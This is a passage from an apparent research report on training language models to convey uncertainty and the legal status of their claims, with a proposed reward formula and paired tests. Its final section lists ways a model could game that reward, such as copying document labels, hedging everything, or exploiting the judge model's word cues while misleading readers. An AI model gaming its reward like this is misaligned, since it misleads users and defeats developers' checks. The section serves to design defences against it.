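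This training raised the cMFG score for faithful calibration from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Asking the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The gains held on two other sets of trivia questions, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Some answers are faithful but not very useful. For example, when asked who directed a film, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us."

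Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, express a model's uncertainty in two steps. First, they use reinforcement learning to train the model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The reward depends on how well the scores match the model's measured confidence, as well as on accuracy and format. A separate model then turns the scores into words that suit the reader and the topic.

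Their main addition is to ask the model what share of its confidence scores it thinks are right. Training then reinforces a good answer more strongly if this self-assessment is accurate. For answers whose scores match the model's measured confidence better than average, the method multiplies that part of the training signal by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts that 90% of its scores are right but only 50% are, Z is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, and the multiplier is 1.84. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2.

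Training on 2,000 trivia questions raised Qwen3-8B's average score across ten datasets from 0.54 to 0.83 on a refined version of cMFG, without reducing its accuracy. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a special prompt. After ordinary reinforcement learning, without the self-assessment, Qwen3-8B scored 0.75 on the kind of question it had trained on but only 0.20 on a dataset about hallucinations. Its average across the ten datasets fell to 0.51, though a developer who tested it only on trivia would have thought the training had worked.

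Liu and colleagues left the wording to a separate step partly because models trained with reinforcement learning tend to reuse a few phrases, and the usual scores don't penalise repeating the same hedge. Human judges preferred the resulting wording to that of Eikema and colleagues' method in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness.

An assistant could also determine a claim's status before choosing how to word it. But the training labels for this couldn't come from sampling the model repeatedly, because a model can consistently misstate a rule's status.

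### Reward models and hedged wording

The rewards in these studies come mostly from fixed formulas. Companies also train assistants with reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer. If people favour answers that sound sure, the reward model will score those answers higher, and training will remove hedges.

There is some evidence of such a bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined the human choices that developers use to train reward models and found that people were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, whether or not the answers were good.

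Both findings concern confidence. "The Justice Department's guidance says not to ask for a demonstration" expresses no doubt, but a reward model might still score it below "You can't ask for a demonstration" because it is longer and sounds less firm. Developers can easily test this with two sets of paired answers. In the first set, the source is guidance, so the flat answer overstates it. In the second, the source is a binding rule, so "You can't ask for papers" is accurate and "The Justice Department's guidance says not to ask for papers" understates it. A reward model that responds to status would score the longer answer higher in the first set and the flat one higher in the second. A reward model that only penalizes qualifications would score the flat answer higher in both.

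A model that has learned to state the status of its claims could lose the habit in a later round of training that rewards short, confident answers, so developers should test its wording again after the final round.

### A proposal for training on status

None of these studies trained a model to distinguish binding rules, official interpretations, common practice and its own inferences. The recipe below is an untested proposal for doing so by combining their methods.

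The data would consist of questions, retrieved passages and reference answers. For each consequential claim in an answer, a lawyer would record who issued the source, whom it binds, where and from when, as well as the claim's own status. A restatement of the ban on papers would count as a binding rule even if it came from the Department's list of answers. Some passages would have no heading or date, and the reference answer would say that their status is unclear. At about five minutes per claim, the rate Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate for their benchmark, labeling 10,000 claims would take roughly 830 hours.

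To stop the model from relying on vocabulary, many cases would come in pairs that differ in only one respect:

| What differs | First case | Second case | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of document | A ban on demonstrations in a regulation | The same words in an agency's list of answers | "The regulation forbids" becomes "The agency's guidance says" |
| The date | A question in 2005 about what staff may ask | The same question in 2015 | "Guidance allows two questions" becomes "The regulation allows two questions" |
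| Who is asking | A restaurant | An airline | "You must not require papers" becomes "Airlines may require papers" |
| A word in the source | Guidance with "must" and no rule behind it | The same guidance with "should" | The claim remains guidance |

The first pair needs an invented regulation, since the real one doesn't mention demonstrations. Invented texts should come from imaginary countries or carry a clear label, because the model may otherwise learn them as real law.

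Fine-tuning would come first, because it did most of the work in GenProve. The model would write a short record of each claim's status and then the answer in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning would follow only if tests showed that it added something. The reward could be

R = A + (1/n) Σ s(c) − 0.5 × H/n

where A is the answer's accuracy from 0 to 1, n is the number of consequential claims in the reference answer, and H is the number of hedges on points the record marks as clear. The sum runs over the n claims. Each claim's score, s(c), is 1 if the wording conveys the recorded status. It is negative if the wording overstates or understates the status, or if the claim is missing. A claim with the wrong content would count as missing, so the model couldn't earn points by inventing a regulation and correctly calling it binding. A second model that can't see the record would judge the wording.

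This example uses invented penalties to show how the status scores might work for the restaurant owner's question. The flat answer presents every claim as law. The timid answer reads, "It might be best not to ask for papers, and perhaps not for a demonstration either. Many service dogs wear vests. I can't tell whether this dog qualifies."

| Claim | Penalty for overstating | Penalty for understating or omitting | Flat answer | Timid answer | Faithful answer |
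|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No papers (binding rule) | n/a | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| No demonstration (official interpretation) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Many dogs wear vests (common practice) | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether this dog qualifies (own inference) | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The timid answer also loses 0.25 for hedging two clear points, which brings its score to −0.75. That is still higher than the flat answer's score, but if the penalty for understating the ban on papers were 8 instead of 3, the timid answer would fall to −2 and score lower than the flat answer. Developers would therefore have to try several sets of penalties.

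The tests should cover fields that the model hasn't trained on. If the training data came from disability, tax and food law, the tests could use tenancy law, immigration law and medical guidelines, including material from at least one other country. A pair should count as correct only if the model gets both cases right. If each pair has one binding and one nonbinding text, a model that called everything binding would get half the cases right but none of the pairs. Researchers should also run a word-counting program on the same material, as the study of clinical evidence did. If that program identifies the status correctly as often as the model does, the test may be measuring vocabulary.

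Training would also have to work better than the simpler option of adding an instruction about wording, which corrected most of GPT-5.2's wording errors on medical recommendations. A developer should first try that instruction with good metadata, and train the model only if too many errors remain.

### How a model could game the reward

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior earns points, including behavior the designers didn't intend. Here, the simplest shortcut would be to copy the metadata. The model could write "the guidance says" for any passage from a document marked "guidance", without reading further. That would be right about demonstrations but would understate the ban on papers. The training data therefore needs many claims whose status differs from that of the document they appear in.

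The formula counts only the claims in the reference answer, which stops a model from leaving out the difficult ones but also lets it add others, such as "Service dogs need an ID tag", without losing points. Developers would have to check any extra consequential claims and deduct points for unsupported ones. A model could also avoid penalties by calling every status unclear, unless that answer counts as understating whenever the record shows a status. And a model might end each answer with "Some of this is law and some is guidance", which a careless judge could accept for all the claims at once. The judge should therefore read each claim with only the words that a reader would connect to it.

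Exploiting the judge would be the hardest trick to prevent. If the second model takes "must" to signal a binding rule, as GPT-4o tended to, the assistant can learn to avoid that word. It might write "Service dogs wear vests, so ask to see one", which the judge could pass as common practice while a restaurant owner takes it as an instruction. The reward would keep rising while readers were misled. To detect this, developers could show samples of answers throughout training to people who don't know the true status of the claims, and ask which statements they think they have to obey.
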